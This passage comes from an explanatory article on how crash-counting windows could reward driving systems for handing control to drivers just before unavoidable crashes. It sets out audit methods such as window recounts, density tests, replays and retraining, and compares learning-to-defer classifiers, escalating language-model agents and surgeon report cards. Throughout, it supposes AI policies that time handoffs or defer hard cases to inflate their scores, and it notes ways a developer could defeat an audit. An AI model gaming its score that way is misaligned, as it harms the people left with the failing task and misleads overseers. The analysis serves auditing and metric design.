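Telemetry, the data a car sends to its maker, can fill some of the gaps. But NHTSA found in 2024 that Tesla largely received crash data only when an airbag, a seat-belt pretensioner or a similar restraint had fired. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record, so Tesla's telemetry probably missed most crashes in which none deployed. Tesla has since published figures for minor collisions too. The daily averages in its dashboard imply about 1,150 minor collisions with FSD in the first ten months of 2025, three times the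 number of major ones.

Most other makers of Level 2 systems that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to tell them about crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a crash may be missing from the public reports if the customer didn't mention that the system had been engaged in the last 30 seconds. A driver who was handed control ten seconds before impact could easily leave that out. A company with poor telemetry may therefore appear to have few crashes after handoffs because nobody told it about them.

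Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three fields from the public files: the version of the driving system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. NHTSA's summary of the files lists no separate field for the moment of disengagement, so the narrative is the most likely place to find it. According to Koopman, Tesla redacts more than any other company.

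### The same crashes under five windows

An auditor who has the disengagement times can start by recounting the crashes using several time windows before impact. Two hypothetical fleets each drive a billion kilometres with their systems engaged, and both companies publish a crash rate based on a five-second window. In the first fleet, drivers often brake late. The second fleet would have had the same crashes, but five to ten seconds before impact, its system hands off a third of those that would have counted, and its drivers prevent none of them.

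| Counting window | Crashes counted, late-braking fleet | Crashes counted, early-handoff fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 60 | 40 |
| 1 second | 85 | 57 |
| 5 seconds | 100 | 67 |
| 10 seconds | 103 | 103 |
| 30 seconds | 110 | 110 |

The published rate makes the second fleet look a third safer than the late-braking fleet, but a ten-second window shows no difference. The suspicious sign is the second fleet's jump from 67 to 103 crashes when the window grows from five seconds to ten. Each extra second in that range adds 7.2 crashes on average, compared with 2.5 between one and five seconds. In the late-braking fleet, each extra second adds fewer crashes than the one before. The engaged distance is the same in every row, so NHTSA could look for this pattern without knowing the distance, provided it had the time from disengagement to each crash.

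Innocent causes can produce the same jump. Drivers may switch the system off when they see roadworks eight seconds ahead, and some of them will crash there. The test is even weaker against a policy trained on a score with no window, because its handoffs would come in the last two seconds, when drivers braking late also switch the system off. Accidental steering overrides can also produce short gaps, as in the 43 Autopilot crashes that came less than five seconds after such an override. The auditor would need the steering and pedal logs to exclude these cases.

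Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the narratives of crashes involving Level 4 cars instead of applying a fixed time window. They counted the system as in operation if a human supervisor had disengaged it to make a last-moment avoidance manoeuvre, and excluded the crash if the supervisor had been driving for longer than that. They classed the system as not engaged in 107 of 977 incidents.

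Teoh and colleagues' rule handles late braking well, but it could miss an early handoff if the company wrote in its narrative only that a human was driving. They also say that reading every narrative will become unsustainable as the number of incidents grows.

### A surplus just outside the window

A finer test is to plot the time from disengagement to impact for every crash and look for a sudden step in the number of crashes at the edge of the window. *Manipulation of the running variable in the regression discontinuity design* (McCrary, 2008) introduced a standard method for this, which economists use where a rule treats people differently on either side of a cutoff, such as a pass mark. If nobody can control exactly where they land, about as many people should land just above the cutoff as just below it. A sharp difference suggests that some of them arranged to be on the better side.

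The test estimates how common cases are just below and just above the cutoff, then checks whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain. McCrary tried it on elections to the US House of Representatives, where candidates can't precisely control a close result, and found no manipulation. He did find manipulation in House roll-call votes, where he expected it.

For a driving system scored by Tesla's counting rule, the cutoff is five seconds before impact. Drivers don't plan their braking around that rule, so a jump in handoffs at exactly five seconds would be hard to attribute to them. But a policy can't predict the moment of impact perfectly, so it would do better to leave a margin, and its handoffs might be spread between six and nine seconds before impact. The density test could then miss the surplus, even though recomputing the crash rate with a ten-second window would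 show it.

Recorders that take two readings a second also make an audit harder, because they log the disengagement time in half-second steps. *Testing for Manipulation in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2016) warns that conventional tests can perform poorly on data that come in steps, and proposes a version designed for such data.

The largest problem is that there may be too few crashes to analyze. Suppose 1% of a fleet's crashes would normally happen between four and five seconds after a disengagement, and another 1% between five and six, and that gaming doubles the second figure. An auditor who simply compared the two counts would need about 70 crashes in those two seconds to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That would take about 2,300 crashes in all, six times the number of major collisions that Tesla counted with FSD in ten months.

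The test is impractical for fatal crashes. At 2 deaths per billion kilometres and one death per crash, the fleet would have to drive about 1.2 trillion kilometres to record 2,300 of them. That is more than a fifth of the distance all US traffic covered in 2024, which Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues give as 3.3 trillion miles in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*.

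An auditor could use near misses instead, by measuring the time from disengagement to the next emergency-braking activation. Tesla attributes about 67,000 activations to FSD over those ten months, compared with 382 major collisions. Near misses don't directly affect a crash score, but a policy that hands off before risky places would hand off many times for each crash, so the pattern should also appear in the near-miss data.

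### Every trip of an equipped car

An auditor can also use a whole-outcome score, which compares the rate of all crashes in equipped cars with the rate in similar cars without the system. If the rate of crashes under the system's control keeps falling from one release to the next while the overall rate stays the same, the system may only be handing control to the driver before crashes, not preventing them.

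Tesla's figures for the first ten months of 2025 show why this is difficult. They work out at 124 major collisions per billion kilometres with FSD, 315 in manual driving with active safety features, and 301 for the two together. FSD accounted for only 7% of the distance. Even if FSD were as safe as its rate suggests, and the cars would otherwise have crashed at the manual rate, it would have lowered the overall rate by only 4%. The manual rate itself fell by about 2% between 2024 and 2025.

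A company could get a clearer answer by sending each new release to a random half of its cars first, then comparing all crashes in the two halves. Owners' habits and the weather would be much the same in both. Improvements to emergency braking in the same release could still mislead the auditor, so the company should give those to both halves.

Outsiders can use insurance data as a rougher check, because insurers pay claims whether or not the system was engaged. Koopman points to data from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in which Tesla's losses are "nothing special". Claims also depend on who buys the cars and where they drive, so this is only weak evidence about FSD.

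Driverless cars are easier to judge because nobody is in the driver's seat to receive a handoff. Teoh and colleagues estimate that, per mile, driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same areas. They could calculate this because Waymo publishes its mileage. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, know of no other developer that has released both crash and mileage data for its driverless fleet. They recommend that other developers release both and that independent researchers get access.

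Published rates can also change for reasons unrelated to driving. Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, compared archived copies of Tesla's quarterly reports and found that the company had revised its past figures in January 2023. The revisions raised Autopilot's crash rate by 12.7% in one quarter and lowered it by 10.8% in another, with an average fall of 3.6%. Tesla said it had found crashes in which no restraint had deployed, crashes counted more than once, and invalid or duplicated mileage records.

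These are credible reasons, and it is better to correct errors than leave them. But moving a tenth of FSD's crashes to the manual column would change its crash rate about as much as the largest revisions did, so an auditor needs to know which version of the figures they are using.

Tesla also merged its categories for driving without Autopilot, and Goodall could not explain the resulting crash rate. It closely followed the old rate for cars driven without active safety features, although drivers usually leave those features on. The most extreme case is the first quarter of 2021. In the original figures, cars on Autopilot crashed about half as often as cars driven manually with active safety features. In the revised figures, they crashed about a fifth as often as cars driven without Autopilot. Goodall considers unusual classification rules and missing data as explanations, and concludes that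 only more information from Tesla could settle the question.

Tesla defends its current comparison on the grounds that FSD and manual driving share the same fleet and telemetry. It concedes that its estimate for the average US car rests on assumptions, but says FSD's advantage over manually driven Teslas is clear without that estimate. Shared telemetry helps with crashes that go missing equally often in both modes, but not with crashes that a handoff moves from FSD's count to the manual count, since each of these lowers FSD's rate and raises the manual rate.

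Koopman concludes that Tesla's report can't show whether FSD is more dangerous than manual driving in comparable conditions. He also objects that the report gives no fatality rate. Tesla says it leaves the rate out because a car's automatic report doesn't record whether anyone died. Koopman replies that the company could use claims from its own insurance business and already has to report deaths to NHTSA.

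### Replaying crashes without the handoff

A developer can load a recorded crash into a simulator, start the replay just before the handoff and make the system keep control. In the lorry scene, the car would then brake from 108 to about 74 km/h before impact. If nobody braked in the real crash, the harm done by the handoff was an impact about 34 km/h faster.

This is direct evidence on D_stay, which crash statistics don't provide. It requires the exact software version the car was running, a realistic model of grip, braking and emergency braking, and other road users who respond to changes in the car's behavior.

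Replaying only crashes also biases the result against handoffs. Suppose a system with a blinded camera hands off 100 times. The drivers crash 4 times, and the system would have crashed 20 times. If the system's failures are unrelated to the drivers', the system will avoid about 3 of the 4 crashes when they are replayed, so the handoffs will appear to have caused 3 crashes. When all 100 handoffs are replayed, the system will crash 20 times, so the handoffs will be seen to have led to 16 fewer crashes overall. The developer therefore has to replay the handoffs that ended safely too.

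A full set of replays can show that a system's handoffs do harm, but not why the system makes them. A badly chosen fault threshold could make a system release control one second before impact and do as much damage as a policy that had learned to hand off unavoidable crashes to improve its score.

### Changing the counting rule

To find the cause, an auditor has to change the score and see whether the timing of the handoffs shifts. As in the experiment proposed for research simulators, the developer would train several copies of the system, here changing only the counting window in the reward. The auditor would then run all the copies through identical test scenes with the same simulated drivers.

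| Cause of the handoffs | Trained with no window | Trained with a 5-second window | Trained with a 15-second window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers brake late | Last second | Last second | Last second |
| Engineers set a seven-second warning | 7 seconds | 7 seconds | 7 seconds |
| The software aborts on a fault | When the fault occurs | When the fault occurs | When the fault occurs |
| The policy times them to the score | Under 2 seconds | Just over 5 seconds | Just over 15 seconds, or none |

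Engineers might choose the seven-second warning because takeover experiments suggest that most drivers need about that long. With a five-second scoring window, it would produce a surplus of crashes just outside the window, much like the one a policy that games the score would produce. Comparing all trips, or replaying the crashes, would show whether the warning helps or harms people, but not why the engineers chose it. If the scoring window changes and everything else stays the same, only a policy that times its handoffs to the score would move them.

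With a fifteen-second window, the handoffs may disappear instead of moving earlier, because the policy can't predict most crashes that far ahead. The auditor should therefore shorten the window as well as lengthen it. A policy that can predict a crash six seconds ahead can also hand off later, so removing the window should move its handoffs closer to impact.

A longer window might also teach a policy to drive more carefully near slip roads, which would change the time of impact for a good reason, so it is safer to measure each handoff from a fixed event, such as the moment the simulated lorry pulls out. The developer should also repeat the training several times with each window.

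If the company uses crash counts only to choose releases, the auditor can do less work by re-ranking all the candidate releases with different time windows for counting crashes after a handoff. If the chosen release falls sharply in the ranking under a longer window, the counting rule influenced the choice, and the auditor can check whether early handoffs explain the release's original rank.

A developer could defeat the test by giving the auditor a different training system from the one it uses. The auditor can guard against this by first asking for a copy trained on the original rule and checking that it behaves like the released software.

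If engineers had set the abort threshold by hand to improve the published rate, retraining the network wouldn't expose that. The auditor would need the design documents, including the results for the thresholds the engineers rejected.

Outsiders can't retrain a company's software, but if NHTSA changed its thirty-second threshold in the planned permanent regulation, they could check whether the timing of disengagements in later software changed with it. They would need to compare similar cars, because a change in the mix of cars can also change how often disengagements appear in the crash data. In Espeland's slides, the share of Level 4 and 5 crashes in which a safety driver had deliberately disengaged the system fell from 28% in 2021 to 3% in the first half of 2025, mainly because cars with no safety driver went from 5% of the crashes to 89%. Researchers would also need to know which software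 version each car was running, which is one of the three fields that companies can ask NHTSA to withhold.

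## Other AI agents that can pass a task on

Nothing in the argument depends on cars. An agent has a reason to pass on the tasks it expects to fail if three conditions hold:

- It can transfer a task to someone else.
- Its score depends on who holds the task, not on how the task ends.
- It can foresee a failure before the scorer does.

An agent has a reason to pass on tasks it expects to fail, even to a recipient that would do no better, only when three conditions hold. It must be able to transfer a task, or it can't escape the failure. Its score must ignore what happens after the transfer, because if the score followed the task to its end, a transfer would help only when the recipient did better. It must also be able to foresee its failures, because otherwise it would have to pass tasks on at random and would lose credit for many it could have completed.

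### A classifier that skips the hard cases

Suppose a program sorts 100 medical scans into healthy and diseased, and can defer any scan to a doctor. If it answers every scan, it gets all 80 easy ones and 10 of the 20 hard ones right, for a total of 90. If the hospital scores it only on the scans it answers, its best choice is to defer every hard one, which raises its accuracy to 100%. The doctor is in a hurry and gets 6 of the 20 right, so patients now receive 86 correct answers instead of 90.

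The program only has to detect which scans are hard, not which ten it would get wrong. The doctor's skill doesn't affect the program's score. If the doctor got 14 of the 20 right, the total correct would be 94, but the program would still score 100%.

The hospital could set a minimum for the program's coverage, the share of scans it answers. That would stop it from answering one easy scan and deferring the other 99, but a minimum of 80% would still let it defer the hardest 20%.

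### Scoring the program and the human together

Researchers have studied this problem for years as "learning to defer". Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, contrasted it with an older method called rejection learning. Both methods penalize the program for errors in its own answers. When the program passes a case on, rejection learning applies a constant penalty, γ. Learning to defer instead penalizes the program for any error the human then makes, so it works like a whole-outcome score.

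Madras and colleagues prove that rejection learning and learning to defer can be made equivalent if the human's expected error is the same in every case. Otherwise the two methods can hand off different cases. In their example, a program is bad at detecting a type of melanoma that lacks pigment, but the doctor is even worse at it. A program trained with rejection learning passes those cases on because its confidence is low, while one trained with learning to defer keeps them because the doctor is more likely to be wrong.

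They tested this by predicting whether defendants in criminal-justice data would reoffend. A second program with extra information simulated the human, and the researchers reversed 30% of its decisions about younger defendants. The system that learned to defer sent the simulated human more older defendants and fewer younger ones. The best versions were more accurate than either program alone, even though the simulated human was less accurate overall than the program deferring to it.

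*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives a training method for the same goal. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the method learns the best possible rule, which is to defer only if the human is at least as likely to be right as the program's best answer. In the invented example, the doctor has a 30% chance of being right on a hard scan and the program has a 50% chance, so the program would answer all 100.

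Their results also show how far the two kinds of score can differ. In a test on small photographs, the program answered 52% of them and got 99.2% of those right. The whole system, including a simulated average annotator, was right 96.3% of the time, so someone who saw only the 99.2% would think the system made a fifth as many errors as it did. These figures imply that the annotator was right on about 93% of the deferred photographs, compared with 95% of photographs in general. Deferral was still worthwhile, and a rival method whose program answered more photographs produced a less accurate system.

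A score for the whole system doesn't guarantee good training. Mozannar and Sontag also tried a training formula adapted from the earlier work by Madras and colleagues, and in one experiment the program learned never to defer. As it memorised the training examples, its measured error on them fell towards zero while the human's stayed constant, so deferring always looked worse.

### When the human's accuracy changes

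Learning to defer requires an estimate of how well the human will do, which can change during a working day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises existing methods for assuming that human performance stays constant. It proposes a method that accounts for workload, and it reports higher accuracy than earlier methods when the program answers the same share of cases.

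Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy patients in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' system learns how a person's accuracy tends to change over a session, and can use the results of recently deferred cases. In tests on photographs, with simulated experts who followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators, its combined answers were 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than those from standard learning to defer.

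They also replayed the annotators' actual answers and found similar gains, but with only 200 answers per person, the smallest gain could have been due to chance. The system observes the human's accuracy only on cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it gets no evidence that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check.

The deferral policy can change how well people do on the cases they receive. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images, all deferred by an algorithm, as smooth or not smooth. People correctly classified 62% of the smooth images when 90% of their images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 79% when 10% were.

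People therefore did worse on whichever kind they saw most, possibly because a long run of identical answers made them doubt their own judgement. Overall accuracy was also lower in the two lopsided groups, at 65% and 66% compared with 75%, but this difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' model.

Ordinary deferral methods can produce such lopsided sets. Pesenti and colleagues tested three methods on chest X-rays, and each deferred about 10% of all cases but between 38% and 48% of those in the rarer class. Suppose the doctor in the invented example gets 12 of the 20 hard scans right when they are mixed with easy ones, but only 6 when they arrive together. A program trained on the doctor's earlier answers would predict that deferral would raise the total to 92, but deferral would actually lower it to 86.

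Asking the human for information is sometimes better than handing over the decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs a case in which the machine and the human have different clues, and each alone is right half the time. However they divide the cases between them, their overall accuracy is still one half. A program that asks for the human's clue and combines it with its own does better. For instance, if the answer is "yes" only when the two clues match, neither clue helps alone, but together they determine the answer.

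### Language-model agents that escalate

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as answering customers or changing code. Many of these agents can escalate, which means passing a decision to a human or a more capable model. The first condition therefore often holds, and the second depends on how a company measures the agent.

The third condition requires the agent to know when it is likely to fail. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested this with eight models on records of human decisions, including hotel bookings, loan applications and comments on Wikipedia. Each model predicted what the person had decided, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate.

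If a wrong action is R times as bad as using a human's time, the best rule is to escalate whenever the chance of being right is below 1 − 1/R. When R is 4, this threshold is 75%. The researchers found each model's threshold by telling the model how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases and looking for the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
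|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A figure over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more often than not even if it were certain to be right. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. An agent that overestimates its accuracy would have trouble passing on only the tasks it would fail, which currently offers some protection against this kind of gaming. But it is also a reason not to trust the agent with the decision to pass on a task, and newer models may be better calibrated.

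When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told Qwen3.5-9B the cost ratio and let it reason at length, its share of correct escalation decisions rose from 62% to 79%. After they trained it on worked examples of the calculation, it got essentially every decision right, including on a dataset left out of training. When the trained model wasn't told the accuracy, it was right about 84% of the time. A model that learns a sensible escalation rule this easily could presumably learn a bad one too.

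The formula can also favor escalating when acting would be better, because it treats the human's answer as correct by definition. Suppose the penalty is 1 for using the human's time and 4 for an error. On a hard scan, the program is right half the time, so acting has an average penalty of 2. The formula gives escalating a penalty of 1, so escalating looks better. But the hurried doctor is wrong 70% of the time, which raises the average penalty for escalating to 3.8.

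#### Customer service

Suppose a company scores its chatbot on customer satisfaction, but only in conversations that the chatbot finishes itself. All three conditions could hold, since an angry message is a good predictor of a bad rating. Transferring every angry customer to a human agent would raise the chatbot's score, even if those customers then waited an hour.

*SCOPE* (2026), which turns written company policies into programs that check compliance, includes a better rule. One step uses the whole conversation to determine whether escalation was warranted, and another uses the final reply to determine whether the chatbot escalated. The chatbot passes only if the two answers match, so it fails if it transfers a customer unnecessarily or keeps one who needed a human.

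The rule also defines a transfer strictly. Opening a support ticket for a human specialist counts, but giving the customer a phone number or a general help page does not. This closes an easy loophole in which the chatbot gets rid of a customer without anyone taking over. But a transfer counts whether or not the human solves the problem. If the policy escalates every angry customer, the score doesn't account for the long queue that results.

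#### Coding agents

A coding agent might work on a task for an hour, break something and hand the task back unfinished. If the developer counts only defects in tasks the agent completes, handing the task back keeps the defect out of the agent's record. The person who gets the task back may be worse off than if they had done it themselves from the start.

*The Handoff Tax* (2026) measured a similar effect between models. A cheaper model began a coding task and a stronger one finished it. When the stronger model received the full history of the cheaper one's work, it recovered less than half of the difference in quality between the two models. For Anthropic's Claude models, such handoffs cost about 4.0 times as much as letting the cheaper model finish, and for OpenAI's GPT models, 6.1 times as much.

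Passing on less of the history improved the results. On hard tasks with the Claude models, shortened histories recovered 65–74% of the difference and cost less than using the stronger model throughout. The recipient's performance therefore depends on what it receives, much as a driver's chances depend on how far away the lorry is. A company will overestimate the value of escalation if it bases its estimate on the stronger model's results on fresh tasks.

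#### Pipelines of several agents

In a pipeline, one agent might plan the work, a second write the code and a third test it. If the system fails, someone has to decide which agent to blame, and blaming the last one to hold the task would reward agents for handing off tasks that are likely to fail.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines a better rule, which assigns blame to the agent that acted at the earliest step after which every possible continuation would fail. In the lorry scene, that agent is the driving system, which was still in control when the crash became unavoidable, so its last-second handoff doesn't shift the blame.

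The rule works less well for the classifier. The doctor could have read any of the 20 hard scans correctly, so no failure was inevitable until the doctor answered. The rule therefore blames the doctor for all 14 errors and doesn't blame the classifier for sending scans to someone less likely to read them correctly. To do so, it would have to penalize an agent for making failure more likely, even if success is still possible.

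Finding the decisive step is also hard in practice. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and had people mark the agent and step responsible for each failure. The best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Models have improved since, but a score based on attributions this unreliable would often penalise the wrong agent.

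None of these experiments trained a language-model agent on a score that stopped counting when the agent handed off the task. They make the three conditions plausible for such agents, but they are not evidence that any agent has learned to hand off failing tasks to protect its score.

### When escalation itself is penalised

Companies use AI agents partly to save human time, so they may penalise every escalation. This gives the agent the opposite incentive, to keep tasks it should pass on. The table uses the same 100 scans and adds a careful doctor who gets 18 of the 20 hard ones right.

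| Scoring rule | Program's best choice | Correct answers with the hurried doctor | Correct answers with the careful doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the scans it answers | Defer the hard scans | 86 | 98 |
| Count every deferral as an error | Answer everything | 90 | 90 |
| Count all 100 final answers | Defer only to the careful doctor | 90 | 98 |

Counting deferrals as errors happens to give the right result with the hurried doctor. With the careful one, it causes eight avoidable errors.

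*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives how strong this effect is for a junior agent that can escalate to a senior one. Let q be the chance that the senior agent gets the task right, L the loss from a wrong result and γ the fee for escalating. At the last step, the junior agent should escalate if its own chance of success is below

q − γ/L.

Suppose the senior agent is right 90% of the time, an error loses 100 points and the senior agent's time is worth 10. A junior agent then does better to escalate if its own chance of being right is below 80%, so one with a 50% chance escalates. If the company deducts 50 points per escalation instead of 10 to discourage interruptions, the threshold falls to 40% and the same agent keeps the task. Its expected loss is then 50 points, while escalating would have lost 20 on average, including the senior agent's time and occasional errors.

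You can't tell from escalation rates alone which incentive is at work. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), which simulates teams of people and coding agents, takes its rates from usage data collected by Baumann and colleagues, in which agents escalated 1% to 3% of the time. Those agents may have rarely needed help, or they may have needed it more often and not asked. To find out, a company would have to check the tasks the agents kept as well as the ones they escalated.

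### Surgeons and their report cards

Human professionals have faced the same incentive. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added figures for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but only as far as the records allowed.

All three conditions held. A surgeon could decline to operate, and if the patient then died without surgery, the death did not count in the surgeon's figures. Surgeons could also notice signs of danger that the adjustment missed.

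Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, used records of elderly Medicare patients to compare changes in the two states with changes elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. Because looking only at people who had surgery would have hidden any selection, they also followed about 1.8 million heart-attack patients, including those who did not have a bypass. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little choice about whom to admit.

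After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were healthier than the trend elsewhere would predict. Their hospital use in the previous year, a measure of illness, fell by about 4–5%. There was no such fall among heart-attack patients as a whole. More of them had bypass surgery, but all of the increase was among the less ill.

Deaths within a year of bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point, so the published figures would have looked encouraging. But among heart-attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by roughly two percentage points, on a base of 9.4%. Deaths in this group also rose in one version of the analysis, though not significantly in another. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

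Earlier studies of New York credited the report cards with large improvements in care. Dranove and colleagues found similar results when they looked only at bypass patients, but attributed them to surgeons choosing healthier people. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards, but other surveys of doctors found little effect on decisions.

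Selection may not fully explain the results. Very ill patients also became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have suited them better. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) points out that patients choose hospitals at the same time as hospitals choose patients, so the two effects are hard to separate. It also reports that Chen and Meinecke later found both selection and better quality when report cards were public, whereas Dranove and colleagues had found selection but worse health among the sicker patients. The 2003 study covers at most the first four years, so it can't rule out that quality improved later.

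By contrast, report cards in California and Wisconsin gave death rates by illness instead of by operation, so declining to operate on a heart-attack patient would not remove that patient from the figures. Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that these report cards changed who had surgery, and readmissions for heart failure fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to other states. We would expect these results from a score that covers the whole outcome, but the evidence is weak because these report cards used less detailed records and California's began only in the last year of the study.

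### Where the comparison with driving fails

Most tasks leave time for a good handover. A driver who gets the car back one second before impact can't ask what happened or refuse to take over, but a programmer who gets a task back can read the agent's notes, undo its changes and start again the next morning. The handover may waste time and money, but it rarely makes a recoverable problem irreversible.

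Users also usually want an agent to stop early and ask. An agent that is unsure which files it may delete should ask before deleting any, even if this makes its record look better. The junior agent's formula also favours early escalation, because the agent avoids the penalty for the remaining steps. If ten steps remain and the agent loses one point for each, the threshold in the earlier example rises from 80% to 90%. A company that treated every early request for help as an attempt to protect the score would push its agents towards guessing.

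Other agents' handoffs are most like the driving case when they leave the recipient little time or no good options. A chatbot that transfers an emergency call after ten minutes of failed advice closely resembles the lorry scene. The surgeons' patients had more time, but a very ill patient whom one surgeon declined still needed another surgeon willing to operate.
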